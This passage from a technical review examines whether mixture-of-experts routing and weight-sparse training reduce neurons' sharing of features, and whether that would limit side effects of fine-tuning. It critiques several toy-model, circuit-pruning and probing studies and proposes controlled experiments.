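Larger networks, with 100 features and ten experts each, had the same tendency. With ordinary random initialization, 461 of 1,000 experts had no overlap-free features, and 387 had exactly one. Giving each expert its own group of features at the start reduced the number with none from 461 to 335. An expert's overlap-free features also affected routing. In networks with assigned groups, when such a feature was the only active one, the router always sent the input to the expert that stored it.

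Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that experts organize around "coherent feature combinations" when initialized appropriately. But the features in these data are independent, so no combination is more coherent than any other. The experts kept some of the features they started with. Testing whether experts come to represent related features, such as those of German text, would require data in which some features tend to occur together.

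### Networks with few active neurons

Sparse activations can reduce how many features share a neuron, even in a network without experts. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, compressed 512 features into 64 dimensions with a fixed random projection and trained a layer of ReLU neurons to recover them. They presented each feature alone and counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of the neuron's total response across all the features.

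Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same error when trained at different learning rates, but differed greatly in how many of their neurons were monosemantic. In one network, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron. The amount of sharing therefore depended partly on which of several equally good solutions training reached.

The group reduced sharing by starting each neuron with a negative offset, so that only strong inputs activated it. A penalty on activations worked about as well, but raised the error if it was too strong. Adding neurons also helped. With 256 to 512 neurons, networks that started with negative offsets had slightly higher errors than those that didn't, but they had lower errors when there were more neurons than features.

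Jermyn and colleagues tried removing connections at random to reduce the computation that wide layers need. Even modest weight sparsity raised the error so much that dense layers did better for the same computation. However, the remaining connections were random rather than selected during training for their usefulness.

Even the networks with mostly monosemantic neurons received their inputs through the same 64 dimensions, where all 512 features overlapped, much as features do in a transformer's residual stream.

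In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a somewhat more realistic test on small language models, training five-layer transformers on simple children's stories. Each layer of their main model had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could produce an output for any given token. To test a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini describe the text that activated it most, then use the description to predict which other passages would activate it. These predictions were 86.6% accurate for the sparse model, 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons, and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% by chance. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the second dense model to reach the same loss. The test is weighted towards strong activations, so it could miss weak responses to unrelated features.

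The group then trained 1,024 dense neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the sparse activity associated with each dense neuron. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, time expressions and other unrelated patterns. This fits the idea that sharing results from compression. But the figure of 150 is based on which neurons were active together, so it doesn't show that each dense neuron stores 150 separate features.

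### Sharing that arises by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. They called this *incidental polysemanticity*.

The random initial weights give each feature a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the rest. With a penalty on activations, training strengthens that connection and weakens the others until each feature is connected to a single neuron. If two features start with their strongest connections to the same neuron, they may both end up there. When both push the neuron in the same direction, they interfere, and training separates them. But when one pushes it up and the other pushes it down, a ReLU at the output removes the interference, so training doesn't separate them.

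There are about *n*²/2 pairs among *n* features. With *m* neurons, the two features in a pair have a 1/*m* chance of starting with the same strongest neuron, and in half of these cases they have opposite signs. This predicts about *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic neurons, which is 64 for 256 features and 256 neurons. With 4,096 neurons, or 16 per feature, there would still be four. Experiments over this range roughly matched the formula.

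In those experiments, only one feature was active on each input, so the shared neurons never caused errors. If two features sharing a neuron had sometimes been active together, their effects on it would have partly cancelled, causing errors that training could reduce by separating them. Even with extra capacity, features that rarely occur together may therefore still share neurons, and fine-tuning on one could change the other.

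### Toy networks trained on one task after another

None of the networks described so far was trained further to test for collateral change, but Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning*, trained toy experts on a sequence of tasks. Each expert was a single linear function, and for each task the router chose one expert to update. They drew tasks at random from a set of six over 2,000 rounds. With one expert, learning new tasks kept damaging performance on earlier ones. With 5, 10 or 20 experts, forgetting rose at first and then fell almost to zero, but only if they stopped updating the router after an initial period. If the router kept learning, its scores for different experts converged, and it began to send tasks to the wrong ones. Increasing the number of experts from 10 to 20 only delayed the improvement.

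This shows that separating tasks can prevent forgetting, but not that reduced superposition was the reason, because the group didn't measure how experts stored features. The set-up also made separation easy, since each task's data contained a distinctive signal and the router's training error penalized choosing experts whose weights had to change a lot.

A study of dense toy networks suggests that overlap isn't enough to cause forgetting. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) trained a network with known features on five tasks in turn. When each task used its own features, a one-layer network largely kept its earlier skills, even though all the features shared one compressed layer. Features absent from the new data received no gradient. When every feature was active in every task but only some were useful for each, old features became weaker and overlapped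 more, and errors on old tasks rose. Adding layers made forgetting worse, and some then occurred even when tasks used separate features. Masip and colleagues conjecture that a mixture of experts would help, but did not test one.

Forgetting also depends on how strong a feature is. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a dense network on successive tasks while replaying some old examples. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapping faded most, while strong features mostly persisted despite heavy overlap. So more superposition did not always mean more forgetting, at least when forgetting is measured by the length of a feature's direction. They did not establish how closely this measure tracks accuracy on the old tasks.

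## Language models trained with almost all weights at zero

Jermyn and colleagues removed connections from their toy networks at random. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small transformers to write Python and used training to determine which connections to keep. Simple tasks depend on far fewer parts in these models than in comparable dense ones, which supports the claim that sparse networks share fewer features. No published study appears to have tested the claim about side effects by fine-tuning a weight-sparse language model and measuring what else changed.

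### Training with few connections

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels. Their training data is Python code generated by larger OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

After every training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then steadily lowers the share it keeps over the first half of training, down to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The optimizer still calculates gradients for the weights at zero, so a weight can become nonzero again if a step makes it larger than the smallest weight being kept.

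The models also have sparse activations. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes its neurons or writes its output, only the largest quarter of the values pass through. The limit doesn't apply to the residual stream, where the outputs of many layers add up. Some activation sparsity on top of the weight sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between the model's accuracy and the simplicity of its inner workings.

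One component is fully dense. It is a table that adjusts each prediction using only the previous token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

### Isolating the circuit for a task

The group wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways.

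For each task, the group looked for the smallest part of the model that could do the task alone. They call this part a *circuit*, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

The search gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low. Switching a node off means freezing it at its average activation over the training data, which is called *mean ablation*. The frozen node carries no information about the current input, but later layers still receive the average signal they received from it in training. The search stops at a task loss of 0.15, roughly the loss of a model that always gives the correct token a probability of 86%.

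The group compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. These circuits were sufficient for the tasks, since the model could still do the tasks with every other node frozen. They were also necessary, since performance on a task became much worse when the group froze only its circuit's nodes, which the rest of the model could not adequately replace.

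The figure of 16 comes from counting edges, which favours sparse models. If ten nodes read from ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have ten. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if both models used the same number of nodes.

Circuit size is also only indirect evidence about sharing, because it measures how many parts one task needs rather than how many features each part holds. Smaller circuits should overlap less by chance. If two tasks each use a random 16% of the nodes, then on average 16% of the nodes in one circuit are also in the other. If each uses 1%, the average overlap is 1%. But real circuits aren't random, and 20 small circuits could all pass through the same few nodes. The group compared the circuits' sizes but not how many nodes they shared.

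As the weights became sparser, more channels in the residual stream stayed near zero and a few took large values, although the training procedure didn't require this. The change suggests that features were less spread out across channels, but not necessarily that each channel held fewer features.

### Closing strings and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks, whether single or double, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string, where that type determines which closing mark the model predicts.

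The node that carries this copied signal has a consistent meaning across all the training data, including text unrelated to the task. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and close to zero elsewhere. The group chose it as an especially clear example and says that not all nodes are this monosemantic.

The two neurons and two attention channels perform most of the circuit's computation. These four components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may matter little, but changing the components could affect other behaviour through those connections.

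The circuit for counting brackets is less self-contained than the one for closing strings. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested, and compares the result with a threshold. The six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, about 47 each, while the circuit for closing strings has about 10 per component. Another 59 attention channels and neurons, which the group left out of its simplified description, add 1,217 connections.

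A channel with many connections doesn't necessarily hold many features. For example, dozens of other parts of the model could use a channel whose only feature is nesting depth.

But some of the models' nodes are genuinely polysemantic. Gao and colleagues found that, on harder tasks, concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other jobs, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful even to a sparse model. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, whereas large sparse autoencoders have millions of features. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights lowered its loss and shrank its circuits, which supports the second explanation.

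Leo Gao's post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* presents weight sparsity as a straightforward way to exclude "interference weights", connections that exist only because unrelated features overlap. That seems too strong while some nodes remain polysemantic, because any nonzero weight attached to such a node acts on all of the node's features.

### Does pruning find what the model really uses?

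In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and pruned them for three language tasks. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for the two tasks that required a pronoun to match a name. For the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was modest.

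Drori also found that pruning can produce circuits that the full model doesn't use. In a nonsense version of the pronoun task, the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. Some nodes changed what they responded to when others were switched off. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one.

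These failures may be worse than those in the OpenAI work, because Drori mostly set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their mean activation. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but they may be less faithful. Drori adds that the results show a flaw in the pruning method and have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training works.

The bracket-counting circuit passed a stricter test. The circuit averages a signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to treat a nested list as if it were not nested. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three of their circuits by hand, so it is unclear how many of the rest describe what the full model does.

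### One explanation per weight

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one short explanation that holds across all the kinds of text a model was trained on, rather than testing it on particular tasks. This is closer to the claim about feature sharing, since a weight that serves several unrelated features should be hard to describe briefly.

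The researchers set one weight in a layer of neurons to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave the text around those places to Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, which generated 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. They tested each guess by setting the weight to zero everywhere except where the function returned true, then everywhere except where it returned false. If the guess is right, keeping the weight only where the function returns true should prevent nearly all the damage, and keeping it only where the function returns false should prevent almost none.

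For one weight in the OpenAI model, the best function checked whether the current token was "import" or "from". Keeping the weight only at those words prevented all of the damage from removing it, and keeping it only at other tokens prevented none. A function's score is the lower of the share of damage prevented by keeping the weight only where the function is true and one minus the share prevented by keeping it only where the function is false. To pass, a weight needed a function that scored at least 0.75 and was true for no more than half of all tokens.

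The study covered four models: OpenAI's Python model, with about 99% of its weights at zero; a sparse and a dense model from Drori, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories; and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the function | One new sample of text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
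|---|---|---|---|
| Python model, 99% sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Story model, 98% sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Story model, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the more generous results for one new sample, with 17–35% of weights explainable in sparse models and 5–9% in dense ones. The fairest comparison is between the two story models. On the strictest test, the share of explainable weights is over six times as large in the sparse model as in the dense one.

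Part of this gap may arise because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights. Removing one barely changes the loss, so random variation between texts can hide the effect. In Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted when the text changed, compared with about 85–90% in the sparse models. A dense weight could therefore fail the strict test even if it had only one function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better in a comparison of weights with similar effects on the loss, but the dense models had hardly any weights with large effects.

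Weights that fail aren't necessarily shared between features, because the functions can only use nearby tokens and so cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". For example, one weight in the OpenAI model helps to stop strings from closing too early. Its best function scored −0.98 when it could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

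However, a weight can pass without being monosemantic. Many functions only check whether the current token is on a list, and one list contained the fragments "th", "ode" and "b". If a weight were used for three unrelated tokens, a function that listed all three could still explain it.

The results for weights don't carry over directly to neurons. One neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights. Among the 20 with the strongest effects, some raise its activation for verbs of speech, while others lower it for verbs of thought, for "would" and "could", or near punctuation. All of them contribute to a single activation, which passes through the same outgoing weights. Separate incoming weights could protect one of these roles when training adjusts another, but a change to an outgoing weight would change the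 neuron's effect for every input that activates it.

### From a fixed circuit to a changing one

A small circuit shows that a trained model needs only a few nodes for a task. Fine-tuning on that task could still affect others, because it isn't confined to the circuit. Pruning removes nodes the task doesn't need, but many of them are active on the same text and have nonzero gradients, so training can change them and whatever else they do.

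The method for keeping the weights sparse could itself cause side effects. If fine-tuning kept only the largest weights after every step, each new connection would replace the weakest one in the same matrix. The removed connection might belong to an unrelated skill, which could then suffer even if it shared no features with the skill being trained. A single replacement should do little harm, since the lost weight is small, but many could add up. Keeping the zeros fixed during fine-tuning would prevent these replacements.

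The dense table that uses the previous token is another shared part. If fine-tuning changed its entry for one pair of tokens, the prediction would shift everywhere the first token appeared, regardless of the text before it. Researchers could freeze the table, but for a fair comparison they would also have to freeze any similar component in the dense model.

The closest existing experiment is in Sheng and Fu (2026), *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write the next step of simple logical proofs. The models ranged from dense to 90% sparse, with three at each sparsity level. Four of the nine tasks needed one rule of logic, and five needed a combination of rules. After ordinary training on all nine, the models were trained with reinforcement learning on the combined tasks alone. The change in their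 accuracy on the single-rule tasks during this stage therefore measures collateral change.

In two groups of models trained on more varied proofs, accuracy on the combined tasks rose from 44% to 68% and from 47% to 78%. The overall averages imply that accuracy on the single-rule tasks also rose, from about 76% to 80% and from about 73% to 76%, so there was no forgetting on average. This is a weak test of interference, because the single rules are steps in the combined proofs, and practising the combinations should improve accuracy on them too.

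The results also don't show whether sparsity made a difference. These averages combine all five levels of sparsity, and the accuracy figures for each level combine the two kinds of task. Tests on proofs in unfamiliar formats don't settle this either, because accuracy on them was already below 2% before reinforcement learning and could hardly fall further.

Sheng and Fu did find separation in the finished 75% sparse model. They switched off the nodes that belonged to the circuit for a combined task but not to the circuits for its single rules. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. This difference is partly a result of excluding nodes in the single-rule circuits.

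Their comparison of circuits also shows that tied scores can exaggerate sharing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most used attention heads in a dense model and a 75% sparse model overlapped by 0.03 when ties were broken randomly. The overlap had first appeared to be 0.67 because many heads had tied scores and the software broke the ties in the same order for both models.

Other studies make fine-tuning sparse without making the model sparse. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes ordinary chat models but restricts the weight changes to a sparse set, citing the OpenAI work for its design principle. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, by Orgad, Wei and colleagues, found that models with certain weights deleted still learned the narrow harmful behaviour but showed less emergent misalignment. So a trained behaviour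 and its side effect can depend partly on different weights even in a dense model. Neither study tests whether a model that was sparse from the start would have fewer side effects.

### The missing experiment

A small version of the experiment is already feasible because Gao and colleagues released their sparse models and circuits. A researcher would take sparse and dense Python models with the same pretraining loss, using several of each to average out the effects of random initialization. The researcher would fine-tune them on a narrow change, such as closing every string with a single quotation mark, and then measure performance on the other 19 tasks and on ordinary code without strings.

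A fair comparison of side effects would require the models to learn the change equally well. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) describe a useful method in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*. They chose models with similar pretraining losses, trained them on new material such as mathematics or German, and measured both the improvement on the new material and the rise in loss on the original data. The models improved by similar amounts, so unequal learning could not explain differences in forgetting. But the sparse models in the study were mixtures of experts and a related design, neither of which has sparse weights.

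For weight sparsity, the comparison would need further controls:

- **Dense models in which only some weights can change.** The number of trainable weights would match that of the sparse models. If these dense models had equally few side effects, the benefit would come from changing fewer weights, and the sparse features would not be needed to explain it.
- **Models with dense weights but sparse activations.** These would separate the effect of sparse activations from that of sparse weights.
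- **Sparse models with fixed zeros, and others that can replace connections.** The difference between them would show how much damage comes from losing old connections.

The choice of tasks could help distinguish features that overlap by accident from features that several tasks need. A task about formatted strings may use the same "inside a string" feature as closing strings does, while counting brackets has no obvious need for it. If weight sparsity works by removing accidental overlap, it should protect bracket counting much more than formatted strings. If it protected both equally, a more general cause would be more likely, such as smaller changes throughout the network. The researcher could also check, within each sparse model, whether the tasks that changed most were those whose circuits shared the most nodes with the string-closing circuit.

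Researchers couldn't use these models to study emergent misalignment, because the models were trained only on Python and cannot hold a conversation. Training a suitable weight-sparse chat model would take a lot of computation, since sparse models currently need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability.

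## Probing trained models: how many jobs does a neuron have?

Weight-sparse models are still small and expensive to train, but mixtures of experts are widely used, so researchers can compare them with dense models at full size. Nearly all of these comparisons test only the claim about sharing, because they examine finished models without training them further. One group finds that neurons inside experts have fewer jobs than neurons in dense layers, but others argue that most neurons in dense models already have one main job, which would leave sparse designs little sharing to remove.

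### Looking for one neuron per concept

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Jeremy Herbst, Stefan Wermter and Jae Hee Lee compared six dense models with six mixtures of experts. They used 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 concepts from LaTeX (a language for typesetting formulas), 20 from code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as "contains a digit".

For each concept, they recorded the neurons' activations on 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from the activations whether the concept is present. Each probe used only the *k* neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it, where *k* ranged from 1 to 64.

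A model might represent the concept "inside the denominator of a fraction" with one neuron that is active in denominators and nowhere else. A probe that uses only that neuron will be almost perfect, and extra neurons will add little. If the model instead spreads the concept over 30 neurons that also respond to other things, no single neuron is reliable, and accuracy will rise with *k*, the number of neurons the probe uses. Good accuracy at *k* = 1 therefore suggests that the concept has a dedicated neuron.

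The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. Experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron (*k* = 1), while dense models did much worse with one neuron and needed more to score well. Experts had this advantage in all four groups of concepts.

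Most comparisons matched models by the number of active parameters, the weights a model uses on each token. A mixture of experts then has more weights in total than the dense model, which might explain its advantage. To check this, Herbst and colleagues compared two models from the open OLMo family. OLMoE-1B-7B has about 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token. It still scored well above the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion.

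Scores were also higher in models with sparser routing. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 2 of its 8 experts, scored higher than its dense counterparts but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128. The group concluded that sparse routing is the main cause of the higher scores, and that the industry's move towards sparser routing is making models more monosemantic.

### How fair is the comparison?

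For each concept, the group reported the best score from any component of the model. In a dense model, a component is a whole layer of neurons, and in a mixture of experts it is a single expert. Multiplying layers by experts gives the number of candidates:

| Model | Share of experts active | Candidate components | Neurons in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 11,008 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 14,336 |
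| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 768 |

At *k* = 1, each component contributes one candidate neuron. The best of 1,024 candidates tends to score higher than the best of 32, even if the typical neuron is no cleaner. The OLMo comparison equalizes total parameters but not the number of candidates. OLMoE also has about three times as many neurons in total as OLMo-7B. Among the mixtures of experts in the table, the number of candidates rises as routing becomes sparser, which could also explain some of the trend with routing sparsity.

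Chance also has a larger effect on experts' scores. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives one token in 16, or about 310 of the 5,000, and the group held back a quarter of these for testing. With only about 80 test tokens per expert and thousands of experts, some will score well by chance.

The test was also easier for experts, because the group scored each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. Suppose a neuron would respond both to denominators and to authors' names. In a dense layer, its responses to names would count as errors, but in an expert it could get a perfect score if the router sent the names to other experts.

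The filter can also inflate F1. If half the tokens contain a concept, a probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 of 0.67. If 90% of the tokens routed to an expert contain it, the same probe has an F1 of 0.95. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens after filtering, choosing the best expert would favour experts whose tokens mostly contain the concept.

A later study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), suggests that the router's sorting of tokens matters a great deal. It measured how selective neurons are, meaning how few distinct tokens account for their strongest activations. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixtures of experts, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. The check did not cover the models' accuracy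 on particular concepts, so it supports this criticism of the probing results but does not measure how much those results would change.

The filter is partly justified for the side-effect claim, because an expert gets no gradient from tokens it doesn't process, so how its neurons would respond to those tokens hardly matters. But the benefit then comes from the router, and it lasts only as long as the router sends the two kinds of text to different experts.

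A good score at *k* = 1 shows that a neuron tracks the concept, but that neuron may also track other concepts. The LaTeX examples came from scientific papers and the code examples from GitHub, so a neuron that tracked one concept from each could score perfectly on both. The probes also covered only 58 concepts, so they would miss most of what a neuron responds to.

The design controls for active parameters, choice of layer, type of concept and, in one pair of models, total parameters, but not for the number of candidates or a neuron's other jobs. The researchers filtered the tokens to measure how an expert represents a concept after routing, and they don't claim that experts are completely monosemantic. A fairer test would divide each dense layer into as many blocks as there are experts and score every neuron on all the tokens, counting an expert's neurons as silent whenever that expert doesn't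 run.

### What experts specialize in

An expert may combine many unrelated jobs even if each of its neurons has only one. Herbst and colleagues found experts with narrow roles: one closes brackets in LaTeX, another completes chemical names with endings such as "-amine", and a third responds to Iranian provinces and counties. People often imagine broader roles, with one expert for biology and another for programming, in which case fine-tuning on code would leave the biology expert unchanged.

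To find these roles, they gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert contributed especially strongly to the residual stream, and had it write a one-sentence label for the expert. They then tested whether a language model could use the label to tell that expert's other passages from those of different experts in the same layer. They did this for every expert in 14 layers of three models, and most labels scored above 0.8.

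These labels describe each expert where it is most influential, since the passages came from its top 40 out of about 60,000. In OLMoE, which runs 8 of 64 experts for each token, the average expert processed an eighth of all tokens, or about 250,000, so a label could fit those top passages and still be wrong about nearly everything else the expert processed.

The group also wrote test sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word, but only eight experts run on each token, so this shows little more than that the router chose it. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, while a random choice would leave it out 87.5% of the time. The useful evidence is that the router chose the experts consistently on sentences that matched their labels but not on the other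 sentences.

The group's statistical argument for narrow roles is weaker still. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the words that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers the divergence was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they took as evidence of fine-grained tasks. But merging clusters can never increase the divergence, so finer clusters would almost always give a higher value.

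Other researchers also doubt that experts divide the work by subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that are used in every domain. It notes that early multilingual models had experts for particular languages, but that routing in general-purpose models follows human categories only weakly. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing reflects the geometry of the model's internal vectors, which shouldn't be expected to match human categories unless developers train for that.

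Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that an expert specializes in a collection of unrelated fine-grained features. They call this *superposed specialization*, by analogy with neurons that hold several features. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They described these features in words and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with the 16.6 expected from random assignment.

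They assumed that if each expert had one coherent domain, as the rival view holds, its features would fall in a single cluster. That is too strict, because a subject as broad as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters. They also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which may have split up groups of related features. Still, the results are closer to random assignment than to a single topic per expert.

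Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixture. Unrelated features are rarely active together, so they can share an expert's neurons with little interference. Developers also usually train the router with a penalty for using the experts unevenly. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router can avoid this penalty only by spreading each subject over many experts. The second reason seems less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens should cover many subjects, unless the penalty applied to smaller portions of each batch.

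The two accounts of experts conflict less than they seem to. Both groups studied OLMoE, but one described what an expert does when its output is largest, and the other described everything that leads the router to choose it. An expert could produce its largest outputs when closing LaTeX brackets and smaller outputs on ten other topics. Fine-tuning on one of those topics would then send gradients to an expert that also closes brackets. Whether this harms its bracket closing depends on whether the two jobs use the same neurons within the expert, which neither group measured.

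A comparison of matched models doesn't resolve this. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a dense model and a mixture of experts on the same code, scientific papers and stories. Each model had five layers and the same number of active parameters. Using a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes both models with one list of features, they found 18,940 features in both models, 3,226 only in the dense model and 910 only in the mixture of experts. They concluded that the mixture of experts had more specialized features. But the features found only in the mixture of experts were active more often than the shared ones, and those found only in the dense model were active less often, which suggests the opposite. The counts also describe a layer's output, so they don't measure how many features use each neuron.

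### Are ordinary neurons already clean?

All these comparisons assume that neurons in dense models have many unrelated jobs. Cammarata rejects that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and helped discover some of the best-known polysemantic neurons.

Each neuron has two poles, because it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons they studied. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change, and reports that dense models and mixtures of experts now look "roughly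 similar".

The researchers who first studied InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and could then easily interpret 99–100% of those neurons. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts instead of mixtures of unrelated ones. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. If this is right, the original neurons were hard to interpret because the network trained badly, and they could become interpretable without sparse weights or experts.

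Cammarata attributes most remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job extends step by step to related inputs during training. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on several choices, including how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Counting poles also hides some sharing. If a neuron has one job when positive and another when negative, both poles count as clean, even though both jobs use the same weights and training on one could change the other.

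In November, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. On each token, they kept the most strongly active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

This result shows that few neurons matter on any one token, but not how many jobs each neuron has. A neuron could be among the strongest 7.8% on some tokens for one reason and on others for an unrelated reason.

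A separate analysis addresses that question more directly by tracing which earlier neurons activated each neuron and how later ones used its output, then grouping the cases that worked in the same way. Most neurons had only one such group, or one that mattered far more than the others. Given short descriptions of the neurons, a language model could also tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because random text will seldom be on a similar topic. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

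The group's definition of a job puts together inputs that have the same effect, even if they look unrelated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which one neuron promotes the word "John" in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the Gospel writer John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts *at the same time* in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

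The "John" neuron has one job if we count by its output and two if we count by its inputs. Both counts matter for side effects. If fine-tuning taught the model a new name for the password program by weakening this neuron's outgoing weights, the model might also become worse at naming the Gospel writer. The two uses share a feature, so extra neurons wouldn't necessarily separate them.

Weak activations matter more for fine-tuning than these studies might suggest. Setting them to zero barely affects a trained model, but Adam's first step moves the weights attached to them as far as it moves any others. So an update may change far more neurons than the 7.8% that the model mainly relies on for the same text.

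### A test on 23 models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. inneratom-ai extended the measurement to 17 dense models and six mixtures of experts, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose about 20-fold. The same happened in every dense family:

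| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

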